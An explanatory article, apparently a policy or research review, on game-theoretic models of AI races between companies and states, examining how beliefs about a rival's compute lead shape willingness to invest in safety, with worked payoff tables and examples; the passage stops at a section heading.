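# AI arms races and safety: how beliefs about a rival's compute lead affect willingness to cut corners

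## What an AI race is, and what it means to lead in compute

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems before their rivals do. The competitors include American companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, and many people in Washington describe the race as one between the United States and China. Every competitor has limited money, time and computing power, and what it uses to make its systems safe it usually cannot also use to make them more capable. How it divides these resources depends partly on what it believes about its rivals. If a company or government believes that its rival has far more computing power than it has, or far less, does it put more into safety or less?

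Advocates of a large American lead tend to argue that a competitor who is far ahead can slow down without losing the lead. Critics often worry that a rival who sees itself falling behind will take more risks. Both could be true, since they concern different competitors.

### Compute and its uses

"Compute" means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Developers use it for training, experiments and deployment. In training, a model adjusts its internal settings on large amounts of data. Experiments are trial runs that show researchers which ideas work before they commit to an expensive run. Deployment means running the finished model for users. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out that all three are harder for a developer with less compute. For 2024, it cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion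 on compute for training, $1.8 billion on running models for users and $1 billion on research compute, the last sum spread over several years.

Public debate often focuses on the size of a single training run, which can be misleading. According to Epoch AI, final training runs took only a small share of the compute budget for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its total development, including experiments, probably used more.

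A country's compute is also distinct from a company's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves cloud customers and other applications, so a country could own most of the world's chips while its best laboratory ran short of them.

### Compute lead, capability lead, perceived lead

A compute lead is a ratio, such as having three times as much compute as a rival, while a capability lead is the length of time, usually months, by which one side's best systems are ahead. The size of one doesn't determine the size of the other. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, but DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some standard tests with a fraction of the training compute. Efficient engineering explains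 part of this. Another reason is that a company at the frontier pays for many experiments that fail, whereas a follower can see which ideas worked and, as Epoch AI notes, avoid much of that cost. The follower can also close part of the gap cheaply by training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method known as distillation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats computing power as one ingredient of the capability gap, along with research progress and the size of the economy.

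The perceived lead is the lead that a competitor believes exists. Competitors act on this belief, which may be badly wrong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Even within the United States, the uncertainty is large. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of measurement), a range too wide to establish whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more. A government assessing a foreign programme has less information. It also has to guess what the foreign government believes, because a country that is behind but thinks it is level will act as if it were level.

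### Racing to accumulate and racing to be first

The phrase "arms race" covers two kinds of contest. In a naval or missile build-up, each side adds to a stock. A side that falls behind this year can build more next year, and nobody wins on a particular date. In a race to be first, the prize goes to whoever reaches a technology before the others. Economists have studied the second kind for decades as patent races, and Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) trace their work in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* back to those models.

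*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, treats the AI race as a game that ends once one country has artificial general intelligence (AGI). The study defines AGI as a system that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. An end point weakens one of the usual reasons for restraint, which is that rivals who expect to meet again can punish cheating in the next round. The threat of punishment deters less if the current round may be the last.

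Researchers disagree about whether an AI race has a finish line. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would gain a decisive military advantage only if capabilities jumped too fast for others to follow. If progress were gradual, rivals would build their own systems and keep rough parity, and the contest would look more like a naval race. There is also some doubt about whether China and the United States are racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they take Washington's repeated loosening of its chip export controls as evidence that the United States has not consistently raced either. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted.

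Racing, whatever the prize, means developing at full speed. The alternative is pacing: deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

### Why caution costs one side and benefits both

Nearly every analysis assumes a safety-performance tradeoff, in which more safety means less speed or less capability for the same resources. Roussel and colleagues call safety "a tax on capability", because testing a model and releasing it in stages both take time. Safety work also uses staff and chips. A week of searching a model for dangerous behaviour, for example, takes up a cluster that could have been training the next model.

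The assumption is plausible but need not always hold. Abraham and colleagues concede that haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the hasty developer down. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) go further in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describing the checking of AI output as a production technology that can give companies a competitive advantage. If customers pay for reliability, some safety work is profitable. This argument is strongest for failures that customers would notice, and much weaker for a disaster whose victims are mostly third parties.

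If a developer lost control of a very powerful system, or if its system helped somebody make a biological weapon, the harm would reach beyond the competing developers and across national borders. Catalini and colleagues describe the commercial version of this problem, in which firms that deploy unchecked systems keep the gains while society bears the wider risk. A competitor therefore bears the full burden of its own caution but receives only part of the benefit, so it will tend to be less cautious than it should, even if it takes the danger seriously.

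How much danger a competitor accepts also depends on its enmity, meaning how bad it thinks a safe win by the rival would be. Enmity runs from 0, which is indifference, to 1, where a safe win by the rival is as bad as a disaster. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is close to superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the technology instead. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, so its enmity is 1, and it goes ahead because 10 is less than 20. Suppose instead that its enmity is 0.5 and that China would keep control of its system. The expected loss from holding back is then half of 20 per cent, which equals the unchanged 10 per cent risk from going ahead, so the two options are equally bad.

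### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is any money, compute, staff or time used to lower the chance of harm instead of advancing capability. It includes testing before release, research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), security against theft, and choosing to wait.

Outsiders can see very little of a company's safety effort. When a company releases a model late, they can't tell whether the cause was caution or a technical fault. A test for dangerous behaviour may also measure product quality, so it is hard to say how much of its cost counts as safety spending. The share of compute used for safety is harder to find out than total compute, which is itself uncertain. Skipped safety work may leave no trace until something breaks; Catalini and colleagues describe a hidden debt that builds up while visible output rises.

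A competitor can see how fast its rival moves but can hardly see how careful the rival is, so it has trouble rewarding care or detecting a broken promise. Researchers also have trouble observing care, so they use proxies. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, reduce safety to a choice between pausing, which they treat as fully safe, and racing, to which they assign a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

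### Two games

Game theorists describe such choices with tables of payoffs and look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor would gain by changing only its own, even if the outcome is bad for everybody.

Abraham and colleagues derive two standard games from one small model. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

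Take A = 12, B = 2 and x = 0.2 as an illustration. Two cautious countries expect 7 each, the average of 12 and 2. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, less c, and its cautious rival expects 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, less c. If both accelerate they expect 7 each, less c. With a modest shared cost, c = 2, the result is a prisoner's dilemma (the first number in each cell is the payoff to the row country):

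| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7, 7 | 2, 8 |
| Accelerate | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

If its rival is cautious, a country gets 8 by accelerating and 7 by being cautious. If its rival accelerates, it gets 5 by accelerating and 2 by being cautious. Each country therefore accelerates whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 7. Trust does not help, because a country that is certain its rival will be cautious still gets more by accelerating.

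Raise the shared cost to c = 4 and the game becomes a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, after the story of two hunters who can bring down a stag together but can each catch only a hare alone:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7, 7 | 0, 6 |
| Accelerate | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If its rival holds back, a country now gets 7 by holding back too and 6 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 3 by accelerating and 0 by holding back. Restraint therefore lasts only if each side trusts the other enough. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 per cent likely to do the same.

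Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the risks of war and of losing control make even winning the race unattractive. Their payoff table does not quite match this description, since it makes restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. Swapping the two cells in which the players choose differently fixes this. How much trust a trust dilemma requires depends on the payoffs. In the corrected table, restraint is the better choice for a country that sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will also show restraint.

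In the RAND model, the game changes from one type to the other when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 3 in this illustration. A larger prize, a bigger advantage from speed, or more enmity, which lowers B, pushes the game towards a prisoner's dilemma. A greater shared danger pushes it the other way. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise suggests that accumulating risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation. Governments estimate all of these quantities rather than observe them.

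### Four expectations about leaders and laggards

In both tables the two countries are identical, so neither leads. If one country has more compute, or thinks it does, there are four competing expectations about how the two will treat safety.

- A secure leader can afford caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote and criticise. A developer two years ahead can spend six months on testing and still arrive first, provided it knows how far ahead it is and cares to spend the time.
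- Near-equals cut the most corners. When two competitors are level, a small gain in speed can decide the winner, so a month of testing costs more than at any other point. Roussel and colleagues place the temptation to sprint at its peak here.
- A laggard with some chance gambles. It expects to lose if both sides proceed normally, and a risky shortcut puts little at stake that it still hoped to keep. Fernández Domingos and Han, reviewing experiments on tournaments, report that people often take greater risks when their probability of winning is low.
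- A laggard without hope gives up. If no shortcut can close the gap, cutting safety adds to the shared danger and wins nothing. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite economic research in which competition can weaken the incentive to innovate. Giving up the race need not mean accepting the result, though: Katzke and Futerman warn that a state unable to keep pace might try to disrupt its rival's programme, by cyberattack or by force.

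Whether a laggard gambles or gives up depends on how large it believes the gap is, so the same addition to a leader's compute could make one rival reckless and lead another to drop out. How much the laggard's choice matters to others depends on whose carelessness can cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's level of safety matters, so a reckless competitor with almost no chance of winning adds almost no risk. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, one country's decision to accelerate is enough to cause the full harm to both.

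## Models in which each side chooses its safety level once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how a lead affects caution, which the two tables above cannot show. In its model, competitors have different capabilities and each chooses how careful to be. The paper was first a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016. The model is small enough to solve by hand, and several later models extend it.

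### A race between unequal teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which covers everything that lets it move fast, including compute. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Once a team has won, the other teams' safety levels have no effect.

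A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity.

The score is capability minus safety, so both are measured in the same unit. Dropping every precaution gains a team as much speed as one unit of capability, so a leader one unit ahead can take every precaution and still match a rival that takes none. The model doesn't specify how compute converts into these units, so a threefold compute lead could equal a tenth of a unit or several units.

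Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The value of μ sets how much capability matters relative to corner-cutting. When μ is large, gaps between teams also tend to be large, and dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. When μ is close to 0, corner-cutting decides the race, and no team takes any precautions in equilibrium.

### What the teams know

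Armstrong and colleagues solve the race three times, with different assumptions about what the teams know.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing raises its expected payoff by s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes/μ. But it also adds a risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and if this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formula gives s = 1, so the disaster risk is 0.

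Armstrong and colleagues think AI research is close to the case in which teams do not know their own capability, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. For example, a company may know how many chips it has but have little idea how much progress they will allow.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** Take the same two teams and suppose that the rival always sets its safety at half its capability, so that its score is also half its capability. A team with capability x that chooses safety s then wins with probability x − s. At e = 1 the team values only its own safe win, so its expected payoff is s(x − s), which is largest at s = x/2. This is the same rule the rival follows, so it is an equilibrium for both teams to follow it. (In general the rule is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.) The stronger team chooses more safety and still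 always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the disaster risk is one third.

**Everyone's capability.** Now only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't make it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. If the leader chooses s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e. The winner's safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. At e = 1 it equals the gap, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster four times out of five. With μ = 2, the gap is less than 1 in three races out of four, and the average disaster risk is 5/12, or 42 per cent.

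| What each team knows (two teams, e = 1, μ = 2) | Winner's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | The gap, at most 1 | 42% |

With everyone's capability public, the secure leader is careful and the near-equals cut the most corners, as two of the four expectations predicted.

### Why information can raise the risk

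An example shows why Armstrong and colleagues call their result "the curse of too much information". Suppose the leader's capability is 1.4. If it knows only this, it sets its safety at 0.7. If it then learns that its rival's capability is 0.6, it raises its safety to 0.8, the size of the gap. If it learns instead that its rival's capability is 1.2, it cuts its safety to 0.2. In this example, learning that the gap is large raises safety by only 0.1, while learning that it is small lowers safety by 0.5, so on average the information reduces safety.

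The contrast between private and public knowledge grows with μ. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous winner must be weak, and because the strongest team wins, every other team must be weak too. When all teams' capabilities are public, a dangerous winner requires only that the top two teams be close in capability. For two teams at e = 1 and μ = 10, the formulas give a disaster risk of 1.3 per cent with private knowledge and 9.7 per cent with public knowledge.

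However, whether public or private knowledge is safer depends on the parameters. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability, 78 per cent if each team knows only its own and 67 per cent if everything is public. Complete ignorance is still safest, but public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge. Extra teams usually increase the risk. At e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 per cent even in complete ignorance. But when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk. At μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers it from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because five teams are less likely to be all weak.

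The curse concerns knowledge of how far along a rival is, not sharing the research itself, which removes the gap. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that decide once what share of compute to put into capability research, while their safety effort stays fixed. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In the model, they then slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, while the joint pace takes 69 months. Real publication is partial and late, as Gan concedes, and foreign rivals can read it too.

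### A leader that misjudges the gap

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the teams' information is always correct. The following example drops that assumption and has two teams with an enmity of 1. It is an original extension of their model, not a published result.

When both teams see the gap correctly, the leader sets its safety level equal to the gap and the laggard takes no precautions. The laggard expects to lose and values a safe win by the leader as little as a disaster, so being careless doesn't make it worse off.

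Suppose the true gap is 0.8 but the leader believes it is 0.2, perhaps because it overestimates the laggard's compute. The leader then cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.2. It would have won anyway, so the cut gains it nothing and raises the disaster risk from 20 to 80 per cent.

Now suppose the true gap is 0.2 but the leader believes it is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which is too high for its real lead, so the laggard can win. If the laggard notices the mistake, it picks the highest safety level that still wins, just under 0.6. The disaster risk is then just over 40 per cent, about half what it would be with accurate beliefs. If the laggard also believes the gap is 0.8, it keeps its safety level at 0, wins unexpectedly and causes a disaster for certain.

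| True gap | Gap the leader believes in | Laggard | Winner | Winner's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Sees the true gap | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Cannot win | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Sees the true gap | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Notices the mistake | Laggard | Just under 0.6 | Just over 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Does not notice | Laggard | 0 | 100% |

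A leader that underestimates its lead does harm whatever the laggard does. Overestimating it can make the world safer or much more dangerous, and the leader loses the race either way. The last row is the weakest of the five, because a laggard that is sure of losing at e = 1 is indifferent between all safety levels. Zero is the level that fits the equilibrium, but if the laggard happened to choose a level above 0.6, the careful leader would win and the risk would be only 20 per cent.

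### When luck also decides the race

In the races so far the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same scores and payoffs for two states but leave room for luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 in the score gives a 55 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

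When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the equilibrium condition is short: each state's safety is 1 divided by m times its rival's chance of winning, up to a maximum of 1. The likelier the rival is to win, the less careful a state is. Solving the two conditions together at m = 6 gives these values:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
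|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 71% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 82% | 19% |

As the gap grows, the leader becomes much more careful and the laggard somewhat less careful. When the gap reaches 1, most of the remaining danger comes from the laggard's 18 per cent chance of winning. This partly supports the idea that a laggard gambles, but the effect depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the same equations make the laggard more careful, with a safety level of 0.71 when it is 0.5 behind, compared with 0.67 for two evenly matched states. The laggard then gets some value from a safe win by the leader, so it gains less from overtaking recklessly when the leader is more careful.

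Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves a side's odds of winning by more. They also revise the curse of information. States that know no capabilities are still never worse off than states that know only their own, but whether public or private knowledge is riskier depends on m. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

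When capabilities are published, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are level cut safety sharply. The size of that cut depends heavily on m. Two level states choose a safety of 2 divided by the product of m and enmity, which at an enmity of 0.9 is 0.11 at m = 20, 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.74 at m = 3. The worst effect of publicity therefore fades quickly as luck becomes more important. Safety improves more slowly when capabilities are private, because a state that knows it is weak and has to imagine a stronger rival keeps cutting corners, and luck now gives it a better chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the American missile build-up of the 1950s this way.

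How decisive the competitors think the AI race is (m) therefore matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues say m is hard to quantify, but they expect it to be low in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Developers who are confident that more compute reliably produces better models in effect believe m is high, so news that a rival is level would be especially harmful in their case. Thinking that the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet amounts to believing m is low. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about fast and certain progress could by itself raise the risk.

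### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the models described so far, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. This suits a technology that is harmless until somebody completes it, but a developer that loses the race may also have run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give the winner's safety a weight of γ (gamma) and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1.

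The first consequence is that disaster becomes more likely even if neither side changes its behaviour. In the last row of the table, the leader has a safety of 0.95 and the laggard 0.20. If both count equally, overall safety is the average, 0.57, and the disaster risk is 43 per cent instead of 19. The lead protects much less because the laggard's recklessness does harm even when the laggard loses.

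Behaviour changes as well, because each state now receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions. When states don't know their capabilities and are below full safety, their safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − enmity). At γ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.9 this factor is 0.55, so they drop almost half of their precautions. There is no such formula when capabilities are public knowledge, but in simulations at m = 5 and m = 10 the risk also rises steadily as the loser's share grows. High decisiveness and high enmity make the effect worse.

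If one state fears a disaster less than the other, the more fearful state also lowers its safety level, because its rival cuts corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies might be less fearful, based on evidence about military casualties, which is only indirect evidence about how states would behave in an AI race.

### When competitors buy their compute

These models take a lead as given and don't explain how it arises. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead has developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, so it addresses a compute lead more directly than the other one-shot models do.

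Performance p equals B·Xₚ^β, where Xₚ is the compute spent on performance. Safety equals A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ), where Xₛ is the compute spent on safety. A and B are the developer's productivity at safety and at performance, and the exponents α and β describe how well extra compute translates into results. Safety is measured as the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so it has no upper limit. A value of 3 means odds of three to one, or a 75 per cent chance of no disaster. The exponent θ (theta) describes the tradeoff between safety and performance. If it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. It can also be negative, as with self-driving cars, which few customers would buy unless they were both capable and safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, not only the winner.

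**More expensive compute for everyone.** When developers are identical, a higher price of compute raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β, because doubling the compute used for both tasks multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. At θ = 1.5, doubling compute lowers the odds by 16 per cent, because the added capability reduces safety more than the added safety work increases it. At θ = 0.5, it raises them by 19 per cent. Whether scarce chips make AI safer therefore depends on θ, whose value nobody knows well. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with compute according to a power law, but they concede that there is far less research on this than on performance.

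**Cheaper compute for one developer.** A large enough subsidy to a single developer brings the risk arbitrarily close to zero because, as with a secure leader, its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend its cheap compute on precautions. But unless θ is low, a modest subsidy makes the race more dangerous, and Jensen and colleagues warn against judging moderate interventions by the effects of extreme ones.

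They also compare subsidies that halve the price of compute for one of two developers, where one developer is twice as productive as the other. When the tradeoff is shallow (low θ), both developers are fairly careful without a subsidy. Subsidising the stronger one then widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners, so it is better to subsidise the weaker one. When the tradeoff is moderately steep, subsidising the stronger developer is best because it takes some pressure off the likely winner. When the tradeoff is steeper still, subsidising the stronger developer is still better than subsidising the weaker one, but subsidising neither is safest.

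Whether it is safer to subsidize the more cautious developer depends on what makes it more cautious. When the developers differed in how bad they thought a disaster would be, helping the less fearful one was safer in many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried. This is because a fearless developer gives up a lot of safety when it falls behind, while a fearful one gives up little. If the developers differ instead in how hard they think safety is to achieve, it is better to help the one that expects it to be hard, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy.

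Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model in general, so they computed equilibria for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. Their results are therefore less certain than if they had been proved algebraically. The prediction of near-perfect safety also requires that developers want performance only in order to win. If the subsidised developer wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake, it will use part of its advantage to get there faster.

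Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find mixed effects in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms again divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

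### How much depends on the assumptions

The linear tradeoff is the easiest assumption to replace. In the score c − s, the first precaution slows a team down as much as the last, but in practice the first ones probably slow it less. If safety lowers the score by s² instead of s, modest precautions slow a team a little and perfect safety slows it a lot. With an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the leader then chooses a safety level equal to the square root of its lead. A leader 0.2 ahead chooses 0.45 instead of 0.2, and the disaster risk is 55 per cent instead of 80. The leader still becomes more careful as its lead grows, but the numbers in these models shouldn't be read as forecasts.

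An enmity of 1 is also an extreme case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model that equates defeat by a rival with catastrophe, but says this is probably unrealistic, since states would rather lose to other humans than let AI destroy them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where everybody is already racing, lower enmity always reduces the risk. It might increase the risk when a state is deciding whether to break an agreement and start racing, because losing the race would be less terrible.

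Enmity can also change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous AI profits. If the firms pledge half, and value donated money 60 per cent as much as their own profit, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. A leader 0.5 ahead then raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is no worse than the worst a rival's victory could be. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption in their game of pausing and racing, which changes the effect of a lead. Suppose that two bitter rivals each get nothing from losing the race, that there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win (0.1 on the paper's scale), and that a loss of control is twice as bad as victory is good. If the two states are level, they face a trust dilemma. If one has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the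 0.15 that a state gains by racing, the paper's formulas imply that the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races whatever the leader does. The laggard overtakes 38 per cent of the time. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". If a loss of control is four times as bad as victory is good, the laggard pauses too. The laggard's beliefs about the danger can thus matter as much as its beliefs about the gap.

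In all these models, the race ends when one competitor wins. Roussel and colleagues point out that a defeated state might keep going and build its own system, which would expose everyone to a second risk. The laggard also can't drop out in any of the models. Jensen and colleagues say that theirs would describe entry and exit badly, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the decision to stay out for later work. So the models can show whether a laggard with no hope of winning takes more or fewer precautions while it continues, but not whether it would give up.

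The most serious limitation of these models for studying a perceived lead is that competitors may lack information but almost never hold false beliefs. Jensen and colleagues let developers disagree about how hard safety is, but each developer knows exactly what the other believes. Roussel and colleagues leave out uncertainty about the size of the gap between competitors and conjecture that more uncertainty would make a mutual pause easier to sustain. The misperception example gives some reason to doubt this, since a mistaken leader can be more dangerous than an informed one. But being mistaken is different from being unsure, and a leader that knows it is unsure might leave itself a margin for error.

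Every model here with a leader and a laggard, except that of Jensen and colleagues, takes each side's capability as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that technology races are usually too short for a state to expand its budget much. But AI companies order new data centres during the race. A company that believes its rival has more compute can respond by buying more instead of cutting safety, an option that models with fixed capability leave out. Leaving it out probably makes beliefs about compute seem to affect safety more directly than they do.

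Finally, each side chooses only once, so a leader can't slow down and then speed up again when the rival gets close, and nobody can reward restraint or punish a lack of it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a game where two firms adjust their speed continuously. They find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which is nearly the reverse of the curse of information.

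## Models in which rivals can wait, pause or catch up

Real developers in a race can hold a system back for another year, stop work and start again, or catch up with a rival that has slowed down. Five models from 2022 to 2026 allow some of these choices. In them, the gap between rivals affects when each side acts as well as how careful it is, and a larger lead doesn't always make the leader safer.

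### Deploying now or learning more

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft whose details may change, models two states racing to be first to use a powerful new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, which both states can see, and a fixed chance of rising one level each round. Each round, it also decides whether to wait or deploy. It can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster for both states or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. At the top level of knowledge, a state can deploy without any danger. A state that waits may therefore learn to deploy safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

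Whether a laggard waits depends on its enmity and on how well its inferior technology works. The next table is an original illustration in which the leader is certain to win unless the laggard acts now. The laggard loses 1 if there is a disaster and an amount equal to its enmity if the leader wins safely.

| Laggard | Enmity | Attempt wins / causes disaster / achieves nothing | Cost of waiting | Cost of an attempt | Choice |
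|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and hostile | 0.5 | 29% / 11% / 60% | 0.50 | 0.41 | Gamble |
| Capable, mildly hostile | 0.2 | 29% / 11% / 60% | 0.20 | 0.23 | Wait |
| Weak and hostile | 0.5 | 4% / 11% / 85% | 0.50 | 0.54 | Wait |

In the first row, the expected loss from an attempt is 0.11 from the chance of a disaster, plus 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from the chance that nothing happens and the leader wins anyway. The total is less than the 0.5 that the laggard loses by waiting, so it gambles. The mildly hostile laggard has less to gain from stopping the leader, and the weak one would run the same danger for a much smaller chance of victory. In general, the gamble is worthwhile if enmity multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends the race (40 per cent in the first two rows) is greater than the chance of a disaster. The full model has a similar threshold, but the laggard also considers its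 chance of catching up.

If the capable and hostile laggard does catch up, it becomes safer, because it can deploy technology of the same power at a lower risk of disaster, say 1 per cent per attempt instead of 11. Suppose that the leader's risk is already 1 per cent, that every attempt has a 40 per cent chance of ending the race, and that neither state learns anything more. Then 1 in 40 of the leader's race-ending attempts is a disaster, compared with 11 in 40 of the laggard's. Each state is equally likely to end the race, so the overall risk of disaster is 15 per cent before the laggard catches up and 2.5 per cent afterwards.

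The other two laggards add no danger until they catch up and start to deploy, so races against them become more dangerous as the gap closes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore contradicts the expectation that near-equals cut the most corners, but only when the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable. A gambling laggard can also make the leader less careful, because winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so real states could end up in a more dangerous one.

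Both states see the gap correctly in this model, but the illustration shows how a false belief could matter. Suppose the capable and hostile laggard thinks it has an even chance of winning if it waits. Its expected loss is then 0.25 from waiting and 0.11 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.26 from an attempt, so it waits. It makes the attempt if it puts its chance of losing by waiting above 55 per cent. An exaggerated report of the leader's compute could therefore lead the laggard to gamble on an attempt, even though the real gap had not changed.

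### How safer technology can raise the risk
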